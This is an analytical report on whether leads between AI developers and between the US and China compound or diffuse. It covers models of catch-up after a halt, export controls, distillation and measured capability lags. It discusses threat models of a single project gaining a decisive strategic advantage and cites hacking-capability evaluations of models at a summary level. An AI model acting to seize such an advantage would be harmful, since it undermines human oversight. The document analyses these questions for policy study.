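Kokotajlo argued that a single company could get so far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which many people thought it would have to do. The company could use everything that others published while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it would need only to hoard more discoveries than any one rival. Britain had failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo thought an AI project would leak much less than a whole economy. He also argued that leaks and spying would not become 10 or 100 times as fast, because people and institutions would still work much as they do now. A secretive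 company would not necessarily run out of money, either. DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit at the time and was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. Kokotajlo put the chance of a single project getting a decisive advantage in such a future at 30% or more.

In a later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone innovates faster, a company needs more secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

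Suppose two companies each discover 100 ideas a year, keep them all secret, and discover them ten times as fast once they have 1,000. The leader is 50 ideas ahead, so it reaches 1,000 in January and the follower reaches 1,000 in July. By July the leader has 1,500. Its lead has grown from 50 ideas to 500, but the follower is still six months behind, because it will reach 1,500 the next January.

Now suppose that most ideas are public. Each year both companies get 90 ideas from public research, the leader finds another 10 by itself, and the follower finds 9. The leader is again 50 ideas, or six months, ahead. Then research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, so public research supplies 900 ideas a year, the leader adds 100, and the follower adds 90. A year later, the leader is 60 ideas ahead, but the follower can now gain 60 ideas in about three weeks. Those three weeks equal about seven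 months of progress at the old speed, only slightly more than the original lead.

A lead stays fixed in calendar time only if the leader's speed comes mostly from discoveries that its rivals do not share. Spying would shorten the lead further, and so would lost sales, since a company that hoards its innovations gives up revenue that its rivals can invest. But a known leader attracts talent and investment, and its users supply it with data. Kokotajlo still guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start could gain a decisive advantage. Christiano thought this plausible for a major country but not for a company.

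Secrecy has become more common since Kokotajlo wrote. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports Hassabis as saying that commercial pressure keeps companies from sharing some of their research as openly as before. Albergotti adds that this slows the exchange of ideas that helped the whole field advance. A leader that keeps its research secret may gain an advantage over its rivals, but it also loses access to the research they withhold. With several American companies so closely matched, the United States as a whole is more likely than any one of them to do 30% of the important research.

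### Whether AI-assisted research favours the leader

Sytsma's intelligence explosion and Kokotajlo's argument both depend on AI making research faster. OpenAI published the most detailed figures on whether this is happening in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). Its research staff use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to the report, the staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent work for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people had.

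OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November update, estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

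People still supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some who worked on the early stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

The speed of overall progress has changed much less than the amount of work agents do. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. Some of the roughly 17% difference may come from the different periods and versions of the index, or from OpenAI's growing supply of compute.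 The time agents worked for each researcher rose elevenfold between May and October. OpenAI had warned in September that progress would probably not keep pace with such measures. As agents take over the easier tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate limit overall progress, and experiments still need compute.

AI that speeds up OpenAI's work extends its lead only if OpenAI gains more from its AI than its rivals gain from theirs. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. This suggests that the agents are valuable, but rivals have agents too and can pay to use the leaders' public models. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites reports that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Anthropic's Claude.

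Rivals cannot buy an unreleased model. Liberty quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, as saying that Astra was probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. It had made Sottiaux's team so much more productive that they brought some plans forward by six months. Those plans were for products, which are easier to speed up than the next frontier model. Rivals could also use Astra once it came out, but if OpenAI already had a better private model by then, its advantage would start again. Liberty asks whether the private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". Answering this would require comparing the developers' unreleased models and how much each one speeds up research.

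Google DeepMind's recent history suggests that AI-assisted research can also help a company that is behind. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed the unusually strong results of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (Mint, 2026) adds that he credited self-improvement with faster model development.

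The speed-up may have come after the period the October report covered. Kavukcuoglu may also have been crediting AI with gains that came from compute, since Google's parent company expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure. But if Kavukcuoglu is right, AI-assisted research narrowed a gap, because the new models helped Google regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic. In Sytsma's terms, AI can make everyone's research faster without making *a* positive.

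### Locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic has used the idea of a compounding lead to argue for particular policies. Its *2028* (May 2026) says the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a 12-to-24-month lead over China in frontier capabilities. China would then have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for the equivalent of a 2028 American model.

On this view, a lead in compute compounds because more compute lets a company run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which get more out of the compute. Anthropic expects this loop to speed up as AI does more of the research. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing capacity as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

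The lead also depends on governments stopping chip smuggling, closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and preventing Chinese companies from using restricted chips in data centres abroad. American export law allows that use because it covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to change this, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Anthropic also wants action against distillation and unauthorised access to American models, and faster adoption of American AI at home and abroad.

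Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would benefit from several of these policies. It also gives no calculation for the range of 12 to 24 months. "Lock in" is a strong phrase for a lead that depends on continued enforcement. In the company's other scenario, governments leave the gaps open and Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028. Anthropic therefore expects the American advantage in compute to compound into a long lead only if governments also keep chips and model outputs from reaching Chinese developers.

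Anthropic also expects AI progress to accelerate, which would make a lead of fixed length harder to maintain. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, a 12-month lead is a gap of 14 points. If progress became three times as fast, the American companies would have to widen the gap to 42 points to stay 12 months ahead.

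## The view that followers depend on the leader

Chinese AI companies have far less compute than American ones but trail them by only about half a year. According to 80,000 Hours, they could not keep up without American help. If that is right, they would probably slow down once the help ran out, and an American pause would be safer than one would expect from a half-year lead.

MTS Live's newsletter essay *America First* describes a tension in the usual case against slowing down. Some of the people who warn that China would overtake a slower United States also complain that Chinese models owe their progress to American ones. If they do, slowing the American companies might slow everyone, even without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation without much empirical grounding and asks for measurements of how much each new foreign model derives from American ones.

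The AI Futures Project used the same reasoning in August 2026 when it estimated that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt. The group expects catching up to take longer than the present lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. After a halt, Chinese developers would have no improved American models to distil and few new algorithms to copy or steal.

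The group does not show how it got from these reasons to a year. The figure is a judgement, in a proposal that the group drafted in most of a week and described as less polished than its earlier work. Because of this figure, the group thinks the United States could slow down for a while without an agreement and speed up again if China came close, but that acting alone could gain it at most a year or so. The group thinks an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

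### Why the last part of the gap takes longest

Gan's model shows how a six-month lead could take twelve months to close. In its simplest version, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, d, of the remaining gap, G. The follower therefore moves at a + dG. (These letters have nothing to do with the a and d in Sytsma's model.)

In the invented example from the first section, the leader is six levels ahead and both sides gain one level a month. The follower gets 0.2 levels a month from its own research and the other 0.8, or 13.3% of the six-level gap, from diffusion.

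After the leader halts, the follower slows from one level a month to 0.6 when the gap is three levels, and to just over 0.2 on the last stretch.

The follower borrows as much as it discovers when the gap, G, is a/d, or 1.5 levels. Its speed, a + dG, equals d(G + 1.5), so G + 1.5 shrinks continuously at a rate of 13.3% a month. The gap closes when this sum has fallen from 7.5 to 1.5, a fifth of its initial value. The total time is therefore ln(5)/0.133, or about 12.1 months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

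In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/d, where u = dG/a is the ratio of the follower's borrowed progress to its own progress at the moment of the halt. In the example, u is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

A follower that has been keeping pace covers the gap at a speed of a + dG, so the raw lead is G/(a + dG). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which is about 2 when u is 4. This ratio depends only on u, so in the model it is determined by how much of its progress the follower borrows. A follower that borrows half takes 1.4 times the raw lead to catch up, and one that borrows 90% takes 2.6 times. The ratio has no upper limit, but it becomes large only for a follower that can do almost nothing by itself.

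### What a slower leader gives up

If the leader slows down without stopping, the gap narrows until both are moving at the same speed. For a leader with speed v, this happens at a gap of (v − a)/d. If v is smaller than a, the speed of the follower's own research, that gap is negative, so the leader eventually loses first place.

The table applies this to the invented example, assuming the leader changes speed in July 2030, when it is at level 16.

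| Leader's new speed (levels a month) | Time until the follower reaches level 16 | What happens to the gap | Catch-up time if the leader halts later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 months | Grows to 13.5 levels | 17.3 months |
| 1 | 6 months | Stays at 6 levels | 12.1 months |
| 0.5 | 7.3 months | Settles at 2.25 levels | 6.9 months |
| 0.2 | 9 months | Shrinks towards zero | Shrinks towards zero |
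| 0.1 | 10.1 months | Closes after 16.5 months | None |
| 0 | 12.1 months | Closes after 12.1 months | None |

When the leader moves faster, the follower reaches the leader's current level sooner, but the leader is further ahead by then. In this model, Arbel and Tokson are therefore right that faster American progress brings comparable Chinese systems sooner. That gives people who fear what China could do with today's best American model a reason to want the leader to slow down, but those who fear China taking first place have a reason to want it to keep moving, though not necessarily at full speed.

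Doubling the leader's speed raises its raw lead only from 6 months to 6.75, as the section on leaks showed. But it raises the catch-up time from about 12 months to more than 17, because the follower has more levels to climb and its own research is no faster.

Politicians and executives often treat a lead as a supply of months that any slowdown uses up. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "really, every month counts". Amodei's warning about slowing down by more than the lead follows the same logic. In the example, a leader that spends two years at half speed falls a year behind its original schedule, a delay twice as long as its raw lead. It is still 2.4 levels ahead because its follower has slowed down too.

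The lead can also grow back. If the leader halts for six months and then returns to full speed, the gap falls from 6 levels to 1.9 during the halt and is above 5 again a year after the restart. The AI Futures Project has this recovery in mind when it proposes that the United States speed up again if China comes close. The recovery depends on the leader being able to restart at once, with its staff and chips still in place, and on its government noticing the danger in time.

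Half speed shortens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 7. At 0.2 levels a month, the leader never loses first place, but the follower eventually gets so close that the leader would risk its lead by stopping for even a few weeks.

Gan also ran a fuller version of the model, in which AI speeds up AI research and compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the leader spends half its compute on making its models more capable. It could cut this to about 0.86% and stay ahead.

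The number is so low for two reasons. At the same date and level of capability, the follower's own research moves at only 13% of the leader's full speed. In the model, research speed also rises with the square root of compute, so matching that 13% takes only 1.7% of the leader's usual research compute. A leader that cuts that share to 0.5% loses first place after about 20 months.

No government should treat 0.86% as a safe minimum, because the leader has almost no catch-up time left at that share and the figure depends on how weak the follower is.

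### Whether the model supports the estimate of a year

The follower is weak in Gan's model because of the values Gan chose for a and d, which nobody has measured for China. Gan took a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and worked out which values would produce them. In the fuller model, the follower has to borrow 81% of its progress at the start. This share follows from assuming that catching up takes a year, so it isn't evidence for that assumption. Gan describes it as implied by the model and "not directly measured".

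The share also depends heavily on the raw lead. If China would need a year, the simple formula implies that it borrows 58% of its progress when it is eight months behind and 94% when it is four months behind. Both leads fall within the AI Futures Project's range.

The formula is more useful in reverse, for calculating a catch-up time from an independent estimate of borrowing. The table does this for a follower six months behind.

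| Share of the follower's progress that it borrows | Catch-up time, simple formula | Catch-up time, Gan's fuller model |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.3 months | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 9.3 months | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 7.7 months | 7.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |

The two versions agree closely, so the details of how AI research accelerates matter little here. The share of its progress that a follower borrows from the leader matters a great deal. If that share is less than half, a leader that halts has only a month or two beyond its raw lead before the follower catches up.

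The follower's chips offer a way to estimate its strength without assuming the answer. Gan's fitted follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Chinese companies have more than that, about 6%, based on ChinaTalk's report that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. By the square-root rule, this is enough for a quarter of the leader's research speed, nearly twice that of Gan's follower. In Gan's results, a follower about that strong catches up in roughly nine months. With Parrack's smaller ratio of nine to one between the countries, the time would be between eight and nine months.

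This calculation assumes that Chinese researchers get as much out of each chip as American researchers do. They may get more, since scarcity has pushed companies such as DeepSeek to find efficient methods. But Anson Ho of Epoch AI, cited in ChinaTalk, argues that companies with little compute have no obvious advantage in finding better software, because they can run fewer experiments.

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not borrow, which provides another check. If China kept up its pace without borrowing, it would need that long to reach today's American level. The real China starts closer and could still copy whatever American companies had made before they stopped, so it should not take longer. If China would reach the same level in six or seven months at its present pace, and a halt would not speed it up, the catch-up time is between about six and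 14 months. The AI Futures Project's figure of a year is within this range but near the top.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Moonshot's model but comes nowhere near fully explaining it. Thezvi considers K3's benchmark scores flattering but, after allowing for that, finds the model about as good as one would expect from its 2.8 trillion parameters. A company still needs its own chips and engineers to train a model that large. According to MTS Live, American companies have also adopted several architectural techniques that Chinese companies pioneered. Neither observation shows what share of a follower's progress is borrowed, and distillation is only one form of borrowing, but both make it seem unrealistic that a follower could do almost no research of its own.

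### If copying works in another way

An exact figure for how much the follower borrows would not be enough to calculate the catch-up time, because the result also depends on how borrowing changes with the gap. Gan assumes that borrowing shrinks in proportion to the gap, and other assumptions give very different times.

Suppose instead that each of the leader's advances takes six months to reach the follower, whatever the size of the gap. When the leader halts in July 2030, six months of advances have yet to arrive. The follower keeps gaining a level a month and catches up in January 2031, when the last of them reaches it. The catch-up time equals the raw lead, although the follower still borrows 80% of its progress.

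With a shorter delay, the follower would take longer to catch up. If advances take four months to reach it, the supply runs out when the follower is still two levels behind. Those two levels are the work that never leaked, and the follower needs ten more months to discover it independently, for a total of fourteen. If borrowing stopped on the day of the halt, the follower would need thirty months to climb all six levels by itself. That scenario is hardly realistic while the leader's papers and products remain available.

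From the same raw lead and the same share of borrowing, the catch-up time can therefore be anything from 6 months to 30.

Real borrowing probably mixes these patterns. ChinaTalk counts cheaper training data among a follower's advantages, but data takes time to become cheaper. Data that is expensive on the day of a halt will still become cheap a few months later, so this kind of borrowing continues at first, unaffected by the halt.

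Distillation fits Gan's assumption better. A weak model can learn a great deal from a much stronger one, but as it improves, fewer of the stronger model's answers are better than its own. The benefit could fade more slowly than Gan assumes if a follower that is nearly level understands the leader's work better and copies it more completely, or faster if the leader guards its last few advances most carefully.

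Theft fits neither pattern, because a spy who copies the trained parameters of the leader's best model closes the gap in a day, provided the follower has the chips to run it. Gan's equation, in which the follower closes a share of the gap each month, cannot represent such a sudden change. A halt does not prevent theft, and it gives thieves more chances to steal the same model. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out the intelligence services of a major state, and warns that if these companies race to superhuman AI, China could have it right after they do. The group therefore suggests that slowing down while rapidly improving security might even lengthen the American lead at the level where it matters most.

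### A follower that does its own research

When the leader halts, it gains time beyond its raw lead only because followers lose what they had been borrowing from it. Gan works through the case of a follower that borrows nothing but still keeps pace, six months behind. Compute doubles every six months, so this follower needs half the leader's compute, which is what the leader had six months earlier. The follower therefore retraces the leader's path at the leader's old speed, and takes six months to reach the point where the leader stopped.

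Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China works on catching up in chip production, which it expects to take about ten years, and accepts that its models will lag somewhat in the meantime. If the plan works, China will depend less on American research as its supply of chips grows. An American government that counted on a year of catch-up time in 2026 could have much less by the early 2030s, even if the raw lead had not changed.

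A halt by the leader might change how hard the follower works. Gan keeps the follower's programme on a fixed path, but a government that sees the leader stop may decide that it can take the lead and pay for a crash programme. If the follower in the invented example doubled its research on the day of the halt, it would catch up in 8.2 months instead of 12.1. The follower might instead slow down too, as the AI Futures Project hopes China would, because China also wants AI to be safe.

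Reducing what the follower borrows extends the lead about as much as slowing its research when the catch-up time is twice the raw lead. With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, Gan calculates that a 10% cut in either the follower's borrowing or its research adds about 0.6 months. If China were less dependent than Gan assumes, with a catch-up time of nine months, the same formula would give about 0.6 months for cutting its research and 0.3 for cutting what it borrows.

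### After the follower takes first place

Once a follower overtakes the leader, it has nothing left to borrow from it. In Gan's simulations, this makes it surprisingly hard for the follower to benefit from being first. In one simulation, two countries agree to pause AI development for 36 months, but the follower secretly continues and the leader never responds. The follower passes the leader's frozen level after a year and develops AI alone for the next two. When the pause ends, the leader restarts with all the chips it has accumulated, and in less than four months it still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

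The result depends on the follower being as weak as it is in Gan's fitted model. It also shows only who finishes first. A country that had the world's best AI for two years could use it before the race ended, for example to launch cyberattacks or threaten its rival. Gan accepts that a temporary lead may be valuable in itself.

Gan's equations also leave out borrowing by a leader that has been overtaken. The economist Jason Furman, in Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), expects copying in both directions, because China will work out some things that Americans have not. This would be easy for the United States because so many Chinese models are open to download. If the leader in the example moved at 0.1 levels a month, the follower would overtake it after sixteen and a half months. But if the old leader could then borrow at the rate the follower once did, it would never fall more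 than 0.75 levels behind, which is less than four months at the new leader's pace.

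## How long leads between AI developers have lasted

Measured leads in AI range from about a week to fourteen months, depending on which tests are used and whether one compares single models, companies or countries.

### Time at the top

In July 2026, Epoch AI published a count of the days each leading model had spent at the top of its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many tests, so it can rank models from 2023 and 2026 together even though no single test suits both. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 14, 2023, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, at 98 days. Seventeen models led between GPT-4 and the end of the count in June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

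Some of these new leaders beat the previous one by a tiny amount. Epoch counts any model with a higher score as the new leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and led for 61 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5.

A company can stay in first place by replacing its own leading model with a better one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it. Altogether, OpenAI held first place for 194 consecutive days, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. That is more than six months, about as long as the usual estimate of China's lag.

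GPT-4's long lead also came during a period of slower progress. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Yafah Edelman found that the top score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, shortly after GPT-4 lost first place.

The lead has changed repeatedly in 2026. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was still three points ahead on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on November 9. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

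Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat the previous record of 169 by five points. At the recent average of 14 points a year, that is more than four months of progress, yet OpenAI caught up in about a week. It can't have done so by copying Fable 5.2, since training a model takes months. The two companies had been working in parallel, and the length of Anthropic's lead depended mostly on when each was ready to release.

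### Months behind the frontier

Comparisons between the frontier and its followers usually cover open-weight models, Chinese models or both. In 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two groups largely overlap at the top. In earlier years, the best open-weight model was often one of Meta's.

The table combines general comparisons by Epoch AI, some of them listed in its *Open-weight models*, with tests by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's results. The GLM models come from the Chinese company Z.ai.

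| Measured by | Follower | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model, average since 2023 | General index | 7 (lowest 4, highest 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five subjects | 8 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models released January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 |
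| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

For its 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28 and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the two models as level if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag would have been six months under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model to have the higher score.

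UK AISI measured how well models attack computer systems. It gave them five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for technically minded novices to problems for people with a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. UK AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

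CAISI adapted a method that psychologists use to score exams. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On a rescaled version of θ, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, scored 1,260. With that difference, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task would be about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

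### Why the figures disagree

The choice of tests can change the measured lag by half a year. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, included some that are not public, and found a lag of eight months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 also had mixed results in July 2026. In Import AI (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that K3 typically matched or trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the tests that the major companies report, but also showed some brittleness. The same week, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint test of K3's hacking ability. They gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 20 of the 41 cases on average,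 while K3 did so in none. In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the American models.

Tests also differ in how much higher the best models could still score. The table shows some of CAISI's results, with OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini for comparison.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
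| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 87% | 96% |
| Fixing software, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 73% | 81% |
| Rewriting software in another language, private test (PortBench) | 44% | 41% | 78% |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 32% | 71% |

The mathematics contest barely separates a small model from OpenAI's best. It shows no gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI, while the cybersecurity challenges show a very large one. The measured gap also depends on how the tests are weighted. Three of CAISI's nine tests were mathematics contests that the best models had nearly mastered. CAISI gave each subject equal weight, so these contests counted for a fifth of the result instead of the third they would have counted for if each test had equal weight.

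DeepSeek's model does far worse on the private software test than on the public one. Most of the drop is probably because the private test is harder, since GPT-5.4 mini falls by almost the same amount, from 73% to 41%. DeepSeek may also have trained its model to do well on public tests. Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models do this more than others, because their models tend to do worse on private tests.

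Estimates of the lead also differ depending on how points are converted to months. Epoch found an average gap of eight points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. That is four months under its generous rule and six under its strict one. At a rate of 14 points a year, it is almost seven months. Epoch also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

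Percentages are a worse measure of a lead because they depend on where a scale starts. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models were around 3% behind, the smallest gap on record, and Stanford's AI Index has put the American lead at 2.7%. Epoch's eight-point gap is about 5% of GPT-5.5's score, while the 18-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index is 28% of Fable's.

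On Chatbot Arena, only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, because adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink every percentage lead without changing the predicted votes. The 1.7% American lead in February 2025 was roughly 23 rating points, enough to win about 53% of the votes. China Daily's 3% record must also refer to a different scale, since 1.7% is smaller.

The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared open-weight models with the frontier on the day they were released. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But a model's lag is shortest on its release day and grows afterward. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, it was five months behind on Epoch's index, because Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score in November. By May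 28 it was more than six months behind. Epoch's average includes this growth in the lag after release.

None of these lags accounts for price. UK AISI calculated that one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but a user could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

Epoch's measurement, like the others, leaves out the leading companies' unreleased models, so it may understate the gap. A measured lag can also miss a recent jump by the leader. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2's lag of four to seven months comes from a comparison with models released before those jumps. The institute cautions that this lag does not predict whether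 open-weight models will make similar jumps. Kimi K3 did not take control in any of the 41 cases, which suggests that open-weight models had not made such jumps by July.

### Whether the gap widened in late 2026

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. This projection started from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. It assumed that tighter restrictions on distillation would slow Chinese developers further.

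Nine months would be only slightly more than the eight that CAISI measured in April. The gap can seem to widen when one organisation's low estimate is followed by another's high one, even if the gap hasn't changed. Repeated measurements by the same organisation are more informative, but some show the lag growing and others show it shrinking. Epoch's estimate of the lag for open-weight models grew from three months to four, while UK AISI's estimate for cybersecurity fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the gap in general ability also narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months in December 2025.

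GLM-5.2 was nine points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind in November, but some of the wider gap must come from changes to the index. Shortly before the November comparison, Artificial Analysis changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, below the 51 that GLM-5.2 had scored in June, even though it is newer and presumably better.

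Release schedules give firmer evidence of a slowdown. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November but missed the date. Moonshot expected that losing all access to computing power abroad could lengthen the time between its major releases from the usual six months to twelve or more.

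Longer intervals between releases would increase the measured lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a company's models are always five months behind on release day. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows from five months to eleven before the next release, and averages eight. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows to seventeen and averages eleven. A country's lag would rise by less, because its other companies release models in between.

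Predictions that China or open-weight developers are about to catch up have been no more accurate. One extrapolation from June 2026 put the gap at zero on December 3, but a week before that date the best Chinese model was still 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Straight-line extrapolation is unreliable when followers have less left to borrow from the leader as they get closer.

### How the three views have fared

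The view that leads don't last is right that a given level of ability spreads quickly. Chinese developers have usually reached American levels within a year. Epoch found in 2025 that even models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reached a given frontier level within a year. Leads between American companies are often even shorter.

But the gap between the countries has not closed. Several of the scores that Abiri cites were almost equal in early 2025, yet CAISI found an eight-month lag more than a year later. No Chinese model has led Epoch's index. Qian observes that people keep describing China as catching up, while evaluations have consistently shown it behind.

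If leads compounded, Chinese models should have fallen further behind American ones. There is little sign of this when the lag is measured in months. Epoch's average since 2023 is seven months, and 80,000 Hours gives six and a half for late 2026. But the American lead has probably grown in points, because the frontier has been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024. A seven-month lead once equaled about four points and now equals about eight.

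This growth does not require a self-reinforcing lead. When a leader speeds up, a follower that borrows from it also falls further behind in points, but its lag in months hardly changes. The record can't be used to test Sytsma's model, because the model describes an economy with artificial general intelligence.

If followers depend on the leader, their lag should stay fairly steady for as long as the leader keeps working, and this prediction fits the measurements best. But Gan's independent follower, which borrows nothing and has half the leader's compute, should also have a steady lag. The two kinds of follower would behave differently only if the leader slowed down or stopped. The American companies as a group kept going throughout the period measured, so none of the measurements is of a counterfactual lead.

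tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make this point about American plans to slow down. For them, what matters is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed, and they count smuggled chips among the American sources of China's progress, alongside distillation and espionage.

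## How much of a follower's progress is borrowed

In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs about a year to catch up with a halted leader if it borrows four-fifths of its progress, and six months if it borrows nothing. Nobody has measured what share of China's progress is borrowed, but there is evidence on each way progress spreads: published methods, the knowledge that something works, staff who change jobs, theft and distillation.

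Even a large borrowed share gains a halted leader little if the borrowing continues after the halt, as it probably would have with GPT-3.

### How rivals matched GPT-3

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, in May 2020 but did not release the model's parameters. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers came to have similar models. DeepMind had built a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It did not announce Gopher for another year, so outsiders would have thought DeepMind was about eighteen months behind. By the end of 2021, companies in South Korea, Israel and China also had comparable models. Meta took 23 months and was the first to succeed at deliberately replicating GPT-3.

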